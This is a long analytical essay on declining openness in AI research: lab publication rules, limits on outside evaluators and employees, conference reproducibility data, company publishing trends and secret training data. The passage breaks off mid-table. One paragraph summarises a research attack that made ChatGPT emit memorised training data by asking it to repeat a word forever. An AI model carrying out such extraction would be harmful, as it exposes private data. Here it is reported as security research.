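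Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. The timing fits this explanation, but those who left didn't go anywhere more open. Of those who left in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public. The rules may have mattered more to those who founded start-ups or to longer-serving staff, one of whom said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab.

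Companies keep research private to protect their advantage, but they may also lose something when their competitors do the same, because they stop learning from each other. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, based on a January 2026 interview with Hassabis, describes private research as slowing the exchange of ideas that had helped AI grow.

### Meta

Meta stayed open longest among the large American companies. FAIR, the research lab LeCun set up there, published most of its work and released its code. In February 2023 the company offered the weights of its first Llama language model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Llama 2, released that July, was free for most commercial uses. As late as February 2024, Albergotti called Meta "the lone outlier" among the leading companies.

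Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's policy of releasing open models in a public letter in July 2024. He wrote that Meta would lose less by giving its models away than a company that sold access to them. Meta also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. He argued that open models would also be safer because more people could examine them. Because the policy rested largely on Meta's commercial position, it could change if that position changed.

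Meta's position on open release began to change in the summer of 2025. The company spent heavily to hire researchers for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and on 30 July Zuckerberg wrote that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the group launched its first model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

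Meta's rules for papers apparently tightened too. The Information reported in October 2025, citing unnamed people, that FAIR's papers now had to pass an additional review before publication, and that LeCun had objected. He left Meta soon afterwards to found a company. The extra review is known only from this report, and its effect on FAIR's output is uncertain.

### Anthropic

Anthropic did not go through the same change, because it started in 2021 with a more restrictive policy. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it generally does not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks in general, because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It publishes much of its safety research, including work on how models function internally.

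A year later, Anthropic told Albergotti that it was still committed to publishing all its safety research but held back its capabilities findings for competitive purposes. This reason and the earlier one can both be true, and they support the same rule. Both should also weaken with age, since publishing a technique that every competitor already uses would neither speed up the field nor reduce Anthropic's lead. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both retired models whose training details they never published. The risk of copyright claims over old training data could explain some of that, but neither company has given it as a reason.

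Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from the results. Anthropic presented it as a way to make models harmless with less human labour. It also makes models more useful, because training on a model's own judgements is much cheaper than paying people to rate answers. Under Anthropic's policy, the company decides whether such work counts as safety or capabilities, and outsiders see only what it has classed as safety.

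### What outside evaluators may publish

In 2026 the labs also began to let outsiders inspect their private models and internal data. The inspectors' reports give the public a new source of information, but the company has to agree to what they may include. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

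The companies were apparently less generous in private negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone evaluating one lab from working at another at the same time.

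Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to two sources, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports until those firms were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. Its usual practice, according to the company, was to take out secret details, and evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

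Anthropic's reply confirms part of the allegation, since a right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, at least for a while. In the companies' favour, Reuters saw a contract stating that labs already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its results, but that some information must stay private because it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto.

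METR published its first reports under this arrangement on 5 November. It had been studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had no veto, but it could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing information. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

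Evaluators were free to publish their conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have removed the second conclusion. But readers can examine only some of the evidence for it, and otherwise have to trust METR.

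Earlier reviews had lost less to redaction. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March 2026, it could read five passages that were missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a month of testing with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. The topic probably explains the difference, since the best evidence of how fast a lab's research is going is the research itself, which is also what the lab most wants to hide. One of Reuters' unnamed sources had predicted this kind of conflict, saying that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

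The fear of leaks has some basis, because evaluators see things that rivals would pay for. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tries to reduce the risk by sorting information into six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Evaluators still remember what they learned, but the labs accept the same risk from their own employees, who often move between labs, and six evaluators add little to it.

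### What employees may say

Employees face limits on speech as well as on papers. Confidentiality agreements cover secrets, while non-disparagement agreements cover criticism, even when it relies only on public facts. A former employee bound by a non-disparagement agreement cannot freely say that one of the company's published results is wrong. This conflicts with organized scepticism, another of Merton's rules, which calls for testing every claim whoever makes it.

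In May 2024, Vox revealed, based on OpenAI's exit documents, that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. A few weeks later, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about reporting dangers. Computer Weekly reported that they accepted that staff should first use an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body where such a channel exists. Until one does, they wrote, employees should be free to take their concerns to the public.

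In November 2026 the Washington Post reported a similar complaint at Google DeepMind in London. According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), many employees had signed a non-disparagement agreement as a condition of their jobs, and dozens took part in a discussion group about it. Some compared the agreement to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One said that the public often learns about possible harms from AI only when employees speak. All the staff quoted were anonymous, and the article includes no reply from Google. Companies usually defend such clauses as protection against damaging attacks by people whose inside knowledge makes them sound authoritative.

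It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause or would try to. British law voids any agreement that prevents a worker from reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety in the ways the law protects. Under these rules, going to a regulator is fairly safe, but going to a newspaper is much harder to justify, and a purely scientific disagreement would usually not be protected. One employee told the Post that even an unenforceable clause works, because its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

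## What the published record shows

Papers at the main deep learning conferences come with much more code and data than they did ten years ago. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that open science in the field is declining, because papers should come with less if tighter company rules had made the field more secretive overall.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, collected 56,800 papers from the main programmes of five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) between 2014 and 2024. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each paper and identified 52,328 that reported experiments. It then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of these, covering code, data, the split between training and test data, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and the experimental setup.

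| Share of papers with experiments | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

To check the model, the researchers labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. The model's labels matched theirs for 93 percent of the papers on code and 94 percent on open data. The match was lower on the experimental setup, at 80 percent, but errors of this size cannot explain a rise from 13 to 69 percent.

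The two main measures are easier to satisfy than their names suggest. A paper counted as having "open data" if it used a well-known public dataset such as ImageNet, which is why the figure was already 68 percent in 2014 and most of the later improvement came from code. A paper counted as having "open code" if it gave a link, whether or not the link worked or the code was complete. Coakley and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to run the code shared with computer science papers, which succeeded for fewer than half of them. The collection also leaves out what companies release outside these conferences, including the technical reports on their best models.

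### Two small samples behind one estimate

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that other researchers could reproduce 28 percent of the 2014 papers and 64 percent of the 2024 ones. They based these estimates on two success rates from an earlier replication study and did not rerun any experiments themselves. In that study, researchers reached the original conclusions for six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86 percent) and for five of the fifteen that shared only data (33 percent).

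Let *b* be the share of papers with both code and open data, and *d* the share with open data alone. The estimate is

r = 0.86b + 0.33d

2014: 0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57% = 28%

2024: 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% = 64%

Papers that use private data count as irreproducible in *r*. Among papers with open data only, the same rates give 42 percent for 2014 and 70 percent for 2024.

The 86 percent is based on only seven papers. If one more of them had failed, the 2024 estimate would be 55 percent instead of 64. With samples this small, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 97 percent for papers with code, and from about 15 to 58 percent for papers without it. Both rates could be 50 percent, in which case sharing code would make no difference and the estimate would have risen only from 34 to 46 percent. In a larger study, Edward Raff reproduced 63 percent of 255 papers by writing the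 software himself from the published descriptions, which suggests a higher rate for papers without code. If 63 percent replaces the 33 in the formula, the estimate would have risen from 46 to 72 percent.

The estimate rises under all these assumptions, but the claim that reproducibility more than doubled depends on the two particular rates used. Coakley and colleagues call it highly uncertain, and they had to assume that the rates stayed constant for eleven years. The few authors who shared code in 2014 were probably unusually careful, whereas most authors shared it by 2024, so a link to code may now be weaker evidence of a paper's quality.

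### Why checklists made little difference

Between 2019 and 2023, NeurIPS, AAAI, IJCAI and ICML each introduced a reproducibility checklist, a form on which authors state what they have documented and shared. ICLR invited authors to add an optional statement in 2022. If the checklists worked, documentation should have improved faster after the conferences adopted them.

Coakley and colleagues fitted two trend lines to each of the seven items at each of the five conferences, one for the years before the checklist and one for the years after, giving 35 pairs of slopes. If the checklists had no effect, the slope should rise in about half the pairs. It rose in 15 of the 35 (p = 0.84). At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 4.9 after it.

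Hardware was the exception. Authors began to describe their machines more often at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the yearly gain rose from 0.8 points to 11.7. A reminder was probably enough because a sentence about graphics chips takes almost no effort to write and reveals nothing sensitive, whereas cleaning up a codebase for others to use takes work.

The test could have missed some real effects. The open data share was near 90 percent and could not keep climbing at its old rate, which would hide any benefit. A sudden jump in the year of the checklist would not change the slope afterwards. Researchers also submit to several of these conferences, so the NeurIPS form may have changed what they did at the others before those had their own forms. Still, code sharing was growing at about the same speed before any conference asked for it. Authors either thought they ought to share or saw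 some advantage in it, such as more users and citations.

### Papers from companies

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as a company paper if at least one author worked for a company. The share of such papers rose from 2014 onward, peaked between 2018 and 2021, and then fell noticeably.

Over the same period, the company papers became better documented. For each combination of item, conference and year, the researchers compared the rates for academic and company papers. Academic papers had the higher rate in most comparisons up to 2017, and company papers did in most from 2018 onwards. Over the whole period, company papers were ahead in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

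Company papers were ahead of academic papers mainly in describing the data split, hardware and experimental setup. In recent years they were usually ahead on open data too. Academic papers had the higher rate of sharing code, which is also what a competitor would most like to have, at nearly every conference in nearly every year, including the latest ones. These comparisons show only which group was ahead, not by how much, so the gap on code could be small.

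Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic work, written by people with academic habits on subjects that no longer give the company an edge. If so, company papers look more open partly because companies have stopped publishing the work they keep secret.

Suppose, for example, that a company's researchers produce 100 results a year. At first the company lets them publish 60, and 30 percent of the papers come with code. Later it lets them publish only 20, and 80 percent of the papers come with code.

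| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 100 | 100 |
| Papers | 60 | 20 |
| Share of papers with code | 30% | 80% |
| Results with code | 18 | 16 |
| Papers without code | 42 | 4 |
| Unpublished results | 40 | 80 |

Outsiders can now check 16 results instead of 18, and they have lost 38 papers that came without code but still told them what the company had tried. The company would still seem far more open to anyone who looked only at the papers. But if it published 23 papers a year, with 80 percent of them sharing code, it would match its earlier 18 open results.

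Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real company, because they don't know how many results it leaves unpublished. Indirect evidence suggests that companies do choose which results to publish. Researchers publish much less after they join a company, and Albergotti reported in 2024 that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing. But a smaller company share of papers does not have to mean fewer company papers. The five conferences accepted 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the company share would have had to fall by 45 percent before the number of company papers fell.

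### Why counts of company involvement disagree

Other studies of company involvement report very different figures. Much of the difference comes from what they count.

The strictest measure of company involvement is funding. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Max Gnewuch and his co-authors searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten conferences for company funders. They found company funding in 4 percent of the papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and a company's own researchers may not think of their salaries as funding. The publication database also didn't cover NeurIPS, the largest of Coakley and colleagues' conferences, so they replaced it with another conference.

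Counting authors gives higher numbers, but publication databases often omit authors' employers. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) therefore extracted employers from the PDFs of 20,549 AAAI and IJCAI papers. They found that 1,919 of the papers, about 9 percent, had authors from both companies and universities. This share was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then declined.

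Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied preprints instead, using arXiv's artificial intelligence category, which grew from 12,520 papers in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Their software found a company author on 26 percent of the 2021 papers and 22 percent of the 2025 papers, but it could not identify the authors' employers for about a third of the papers. The researchers inspected 50 of these by hand for each year and found a company author on 30 percent of the 2021 sample and 38 percent of the 2025 sample. If the samples are typical, companies took part in about 36 percent of all the papers in both years. Samples of 50 leave a margin of error of roughly five points on that figure, so the share could have risen or fallen a little.

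| What counts as company involvement | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company named as a funder | Ten conferences | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Company and university authors together | AAAI and IJCAI | 9% over 2010–2023, with a peak in 2020–2021 |
| At least one company author | Five conferences | Peak in 2018–2021, then a fall |
| At least one company author | arXiv preprints in AI | About 36% in 2021 and 2025 |

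Conferences and preprints may really have diverged, since a company that finds peer review slow can post a preprint without submitting the paper to a conference. Larger research teams also raise the share of papers with at least one company author, even if companies hire nobody. If one author in ten works for a company and teams form at random, 27 percent of three-person papers will include a company author, as will 47 percent of six-person papers.

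Maganur and Kejriwal corrected for this by dividing the actual share of joint company and university papers by the share that random teams of the same sizes would produce. This ratio was well below one in every large subfield, so the two groups still mostly work apart. But researchers usually write with colleagues at their own institution, so almost any two kinds of institution would score below one.

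The trend also depends on the starting year. According to MIT Sloan, papers with company co-authors have nearly doubled since 2000, which is compatible with a fall in such papers at conferences since 2020.

Company-funded papers seem to have unusual influence, so a fall in their number would matter more. Among the papers from 2018 to 2022 that Gnewuch and his co-authors studied, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. These medians are a fairer guide than the study's percentages of highly cited papers, which were 12 percent for company-funded papers and 4 percent and 2 percent for the other groups. Those percentages come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index grows more slowly than the size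 of the group, so the division favours small groups, and company-funded papers were by far the smallest group, with 4,801 papers against 25,190 and 19,820.

Funding also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and his co-authors say that it accounts for 13.3 percent, but 0.133 is their correlation coefficient, which has to be squared to give the share of variation explained. Squaring it gives less than 2 percent.

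The study's title also describes the company-funded papers as insular. They cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more often than average, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each cited their own group at rates even further above average.

### Startups that hardly publish

Conference counts cover the companies that publish, and some of the most valuable AI companies hardly do. In July 2026 John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of science at Stanford, and his colleagues posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* on the preprint server bioRxiv. A unicorn is a private company worth more than $1 billion. In 2015 Ioannidis had pointed out that Theranos, a celebrated blood-testing startup that later turned out to be a fraud, had published no peer-reviewed research. He wanted to know whether AI startups followed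 a similar pattern.

China Science Daily's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026) describes a study of all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. Researchers counted the journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints that had a company researcher as first or corresponding author, the two positions that usually indicate a leading role. They found 2,077, including 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none, and together the startups produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers that came out in 2025. The top 5 percent of companies received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40 percent. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

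Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face replied that startups work much faster than peer review and have moved their research to blog posts and technical reports, often with code or data attached. Ioannidis's group did not track these. Ghosh thinks it matters little whether a finding appears in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify it and build on it. By that standard, DeepSeek's release of R1 contributed more than many papers do. The GPT-4 report does not meet the standard, so Ghosh's objection holds for some startups but not others.

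The counting rule also leaves out papers that a university led with a startup's help. Many of the 317 may do no research worth publishing, since a company can be worth a billion dollars for a good product built on another company's model. The finding is more informative about the startups that train frontier models, which the studies of researchers' moves largely missed. But it cannot show that startups have become more secretive, because those that have never published have not reduced their publishing.

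OpenAI's record is more informative because it goes back some years. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks companies' AI research, counts 166 articles by OpenAI between 2015 and 2025. OpenAI ranks only 70th by number of articles among the companies ETO tracks, but its articles average 1,326 citations each, the most of any company. ETO also records an 11 percent decline in OpenAI's public AI research over a period starting in 2020. The startup study left out the largest publishers, Google and Microsoft, because they are publicly traded and so are not unicorns. They led all companies in publications and citations between 2010 and 2023, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023).

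### What researchers expect of one another

Counts of papers cannot measure the norm of open science itself, so Houssard tried to study it more directly by comparing how academics and company researchers treat their papers and code. He took about 9,250 papers from Papers with Code, a website that linked preprints to the software behind them. Academic teams wrote almost 80 percent of the papers in his sample, mixed teams 15.5 percent and company teams about 5 percent.

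| | Academic teams | Mixed teams | Company teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of preprints that went on to formal publication | 23.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| Average time to formal publication | 1.0 years | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |

The rates are surprisingly low even for academics, probably because the database behind them misses many conference papers, as Yamauchi and Katsurai noted. If it misses them equally for all three groups, the ranking still holds. Company researchers also published in a smaller set of outlets, mostly prestigious ones. Houssard concludes that they are free to be selective, whereas an academic career depends on publishing steadily.

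The pattern was reversed for code. Company projects more often came with documentation and worked examples, and they averaged 29 substantial contributors, against 17 for academic projects. Academics were a little quicker to answer users' questions. In Houssard's interpretation, academics treat code as a supplement to the paper, while company researchers treat it as something for other people to use. His sample contains only papers with code, so it cannot show which group shares code more often.

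Houssard studied whether academics were adopting company habits and found that purely academic teams were not. But teams that mixed academics and company researchers resembled companies in their choice of topics and in how rarely they published formally. A professor who works with a company may have to wait for its internal review, or may have chosen a partner with similar interests.

Academic and company researchers have come to study more similar things. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods, tools and datasets mentioned in academic and company papers on language processing between 2000 and 2022. The overlap grew, especially after major changes in technology. But the two groups can work on the same methods and still disagree about how much to disclose.

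None of these researchers asked people in AI what they think they owe one another, as Bray and von Storch asked climate scientists. The closest substitute is the rules AI researchers write for themselves and what they tolerate. All five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' study ask authors about code and data in their checklists or guidelines, while only AAAI and IJCAI ask for pseudocode. So the people who run the conferences regard sharing as good practice but do not treat it as a duty. Coakley and colleagues would like sharing to be the default, and would ask anyone who cannot share to explain why.

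Disapproval of withholding code currently depends a good deal on how prominent the work is. More than 1,000 scientists protested when AlphaFold 3 appeared without its code. In 2024 the five conferences accepted about 3,000 papers that did not share their code, even though they used open data and so had no privacy reason to withhold it.

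## Training data: from shared datasets to undisclosed collections

About nine in ten deep learning conference papers from 2024 used open data, usually a well-known public collection. Companies, however, train frontier models on collections that outsiders cannot download, search or list. This secrecy began before the recent rule changes. Google was already publishing results from a private image collection in 2015, and companies have since also disclosed less about their data.

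### How a training set is made

Developers of large language models need trillions of tokens of text, and most start with the web. Some companies run their own crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many also use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit has been collecting since 2008. The raw pages are full of menus, advertising and spam.

Hugging Face documented every step of turning web crawls into FineWeb, a training dataset it released in 2024. It took 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, extracted the main text of each page, and kept the pages that software recognized as English. It then filtered for quality, for example by discarding pages where too many lines lacked closing punctuation, which suggests a list of links. To choose the filters, it trained dozens of small models on differently filtered data and compared their test scores.

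After filtering, developers remove near-identical pages. FineWeb's makers used a method called MinHash, which treats each page as a set of five-word sequences. If A and B are the sets for two pages, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The software applies 112 random functions that turn each sequence into a number, and for each function it keeps only the smallest number on the page. Two pages get the same smallest number with probability J. The software sorts the 112 results into 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group. The probability of a match is therefore

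P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

Pages match 77 percent of the time when they share three-quarters of their sequences, but only 5 percent of the time when they share half.

Small choices in processing the data have large effects. Removing duplicates across all of FineWeb's snapshots left about 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the test models. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and improved them more. Further quality filters then cut the dataset to 15 trillion.

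Companies then add material that the open web lacks, such as publishers' archives, scanned books, users' conversations with chatbots, and examples written by paid professionals. They also add synthetic data, mostly text generated by other models. Finally, they decide how much of each kind to use and at what point in training.

Companies now typically disclose what kinds of sources they used and that they filtered and deduplicated the data. They keep secret the specific websites, the exact filters, each source's share of the data, the names of most suppliers, and the instructions they gave to the models that generated the synthetic data.

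### Private datasets and public copies

JFT, Google's private image collection, had 100 million labelled images when Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues described it in 2015. By 2017 it had 300 million, more than 200 times as many as the training set of the public ImageNet challenge. In 2020 Google researchers adapted the transformer to images. One of their networks classified 87.8 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly after training on JFT, and 85.3 percent after training on a large public version of ImageNet. Google released the weights of the networks trained on public data but withheld those trained on JFT, so outsiders could check the design but not the best scores.

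OpenAI also withheld WebText, the dataset for GPT-2, but explained how it had chosen the pages. It collected links from Reddit posts that had received at least three upvotes, an easy way to use human judgement as a quality filter. It published a list of the 1,000 most common websites in the collection and how often each appeared. Gokaslan and Cohen followed the same method to build OpenWebText for their copy of GPT-2, and others then used the dataset in their own research.

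OpenAI never identified two of the five sources of GPT-3's training data, book collections it called Books1 and Books2 that together made up 16 percent of the mix. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) slightly overstates OpenAI's disclosure when it credits the company with publishing the data's exact composition.

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers who wanted an open alternative to GPT-3, released The Pile at the end of 2020. It contained 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and an extended version of OpenWebText. Another source was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. Anyone could download The Pile, and many university groups trained models on it.

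The German nonprofit LAION did something similar for images. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, but not the 400 million captioned images it was trained on. LAION assembled a set of the same size that year and one of 5.85 billion in 2022. Both consisted of captions and links, so users had to download the pictures themselves, and some links no longer work. The start-up Stability AI and its partners trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on subsets of the larger set.

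Meta's disclosures about its own models became less detailed in stages.

| Model | Released | What Meta disclosed about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Seven sources with the share of each, such as 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from books, including Books3 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, none from Meta's products |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | More than 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, with a later paper describing the filtering |
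| Llama 4 | April 2025 | A mix of public and licensed data and data from Meta's products |

The original LLaMA paper described its training data in enough detail for the company Together and its academic partners to publish an imitation, RedPajama, within two months. The Llama 2 paper did not give enough detail for anyone to do the same. The Llama 3 paper explains at length how the data was cleaned but does not name the sites it came from. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta released the weights of all four models, even after it stopped disclosing the sources of their training data.

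### What outsiders lose

Without the training data, outsiders cannot easily check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. Yanai Elazar and colleagues searched several public corpora in 2023 and found parts of well-known language benchmarks in them. Such searches mostly find exact copies and can miss translated or reworded questions. For closed models, researchers have to write new tests. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned more than 1,000 arithmetic problems to match an existing set, GSM8K, in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, a sign that they had memorised some of the old ones, while the leading models lost little. Writing new tests costs far more than searching and soon needs repeating, because the new problems can leak too.

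Tracing memorised text is also harder when the training data is undisclosed. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues confirmed that 604 passages generated by GPT-2, some with names and phone numbers, came from its training data, because OpenAI checked them against WebText. In 2023 several of the same researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output pieces of its training data. Without access to that data, they built a 9-terabyte substitute from public corpora and looked for matches. With about $200 of queries, they found more than 10,000 distinct passages. Text memorised from private sources would not have matched, so the true number is probably higher. By contrast, anyone can use OLMoTrace, a tool from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, to search the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the institute's own models for the wording of an answer.

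The data can also explain why a model behaves as it does. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, a model trained on The Pile, and counted how often the numbers in the problems appeared in that dataset. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. The model's apparent skill at arithmetic therefore depended partly on how common the numbers were in its training data. Without the data, researchers could have seen that the model failed on some numbers, but would have had to guess why.

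Undisclosed training data also makes models harder to replicate. Mehdi Cherti and colleagues (2023) trained copies of OpenAI's CLIP on LAION's collections. With 400 million images, their copy of one of the larger versions classified 72.8 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly without any ImageNet training, compared with 75.5 percent for the original. A copy trained on 2 billion images reached 75.3 percent. OpenAI's models also gained more from size on classification, while the copies gained more on finding a picture that fits a description. Cherti and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the difference but could not test this without OpenAI's collection.

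### Why companies keep their data secret

Companies cite competition as a reason for not disclosing their training data. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025, it called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. The concern about competition is plausible, because finding a good recipe for FineWeb took dozens of experiments, and others can now copy that recipe. It is less convincing for a plain list of websites, since every competitor has probably crawled most of them already. Open Future (2024), which campaigns for a more open internet, accepts that trade secrets exist but argues that they should not serve as a blanket excuse.

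Copyright is a second motive for withholding sources, and disclosure has helped people sue. In July 2023 three authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over Llama. They could point to Meta's paper, which named Books3 as a source. Llama 2 came out less than two weeks later without a list of sources. That was too soon for the lawsuit to be the cause, but Meta's lawyers could have seen the risk without it. Court filings unsealed in early 2025 are more direct evidence. They include an internal Meta memo specifying that the company would not publicly disclose that it had trained on LibGen, a pirate library.

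LAION's image collection was also public, so artists could search it for their own work, and in January 2023 several of them sued Stability AI. Developers that keep their sources secret are harder to sue, so current law encourages secrecy. In December 2025 a representative of OpenAI urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether a model had trained on their works, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He argued that AI companies were already working more closely with copyright holders.

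Large collections can also contain material that nobody should distribute. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's larger collection included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Thiel could find the links only because the dataset was open, and no outsider can run the same check on a company's private collection. Supporters of secrecy can reply that an open dataset spreads such links to everyone who downloads it.

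### Websites that refuse crawlers

Website owners have reacted to AI training by closing their sites to crawlers. Most do so with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore it, though the large companies say theirs respect it.

In July 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers who audit AI datasets, published *Consent in Crisis*, a study of 14,000 web domains that had supplied three public corpora. One of them was C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl that Google researchers designed in 2019. Between 2023 and 2024, sites accounting for about 5 percent of C4's tokens began barring AI crawlers completely through robots.txt. Among the best-maintained sources, such as news sites, the share was 28 percent. Sites' terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

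A website can use its robots.txt file to block crawlers by name, but it has no standard way to allow some uses of its text and forbid others. A newspaper that objects to commercial training but would welcome linguists therefore often blocks Common Crawl along with AI companies' own crawlers. OpenAI can then buy access, as it did with the Associated Press, but a university group usually cannot. Older snapshots of Common Crawl are still available, so academic datasets mainly lose recent material.

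The effect of opt-outs may also be smaller than the percentages suggest. Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without pages from sites that had opted out by January 2025, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. The models without those pages did worse in specialized subjects such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best text. All the models were small, and the study could cover only opt-outs made by that date.

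Some academic developers respect opt-outs more strictly than the law requires. The Swiss universities and computing centre that built the open model Apertus applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to pages crawled years earlier. *The Atlantic* reported in 2025 that Common Crawl had collected articles from behind paywalls, and a public corpus built on Common Crawl has the same problem.

### Public corpora

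Researchers have meanwhile published far larger collections than the ones that trained GPT-2 and GPT-3.

| Corpus | Publisher | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
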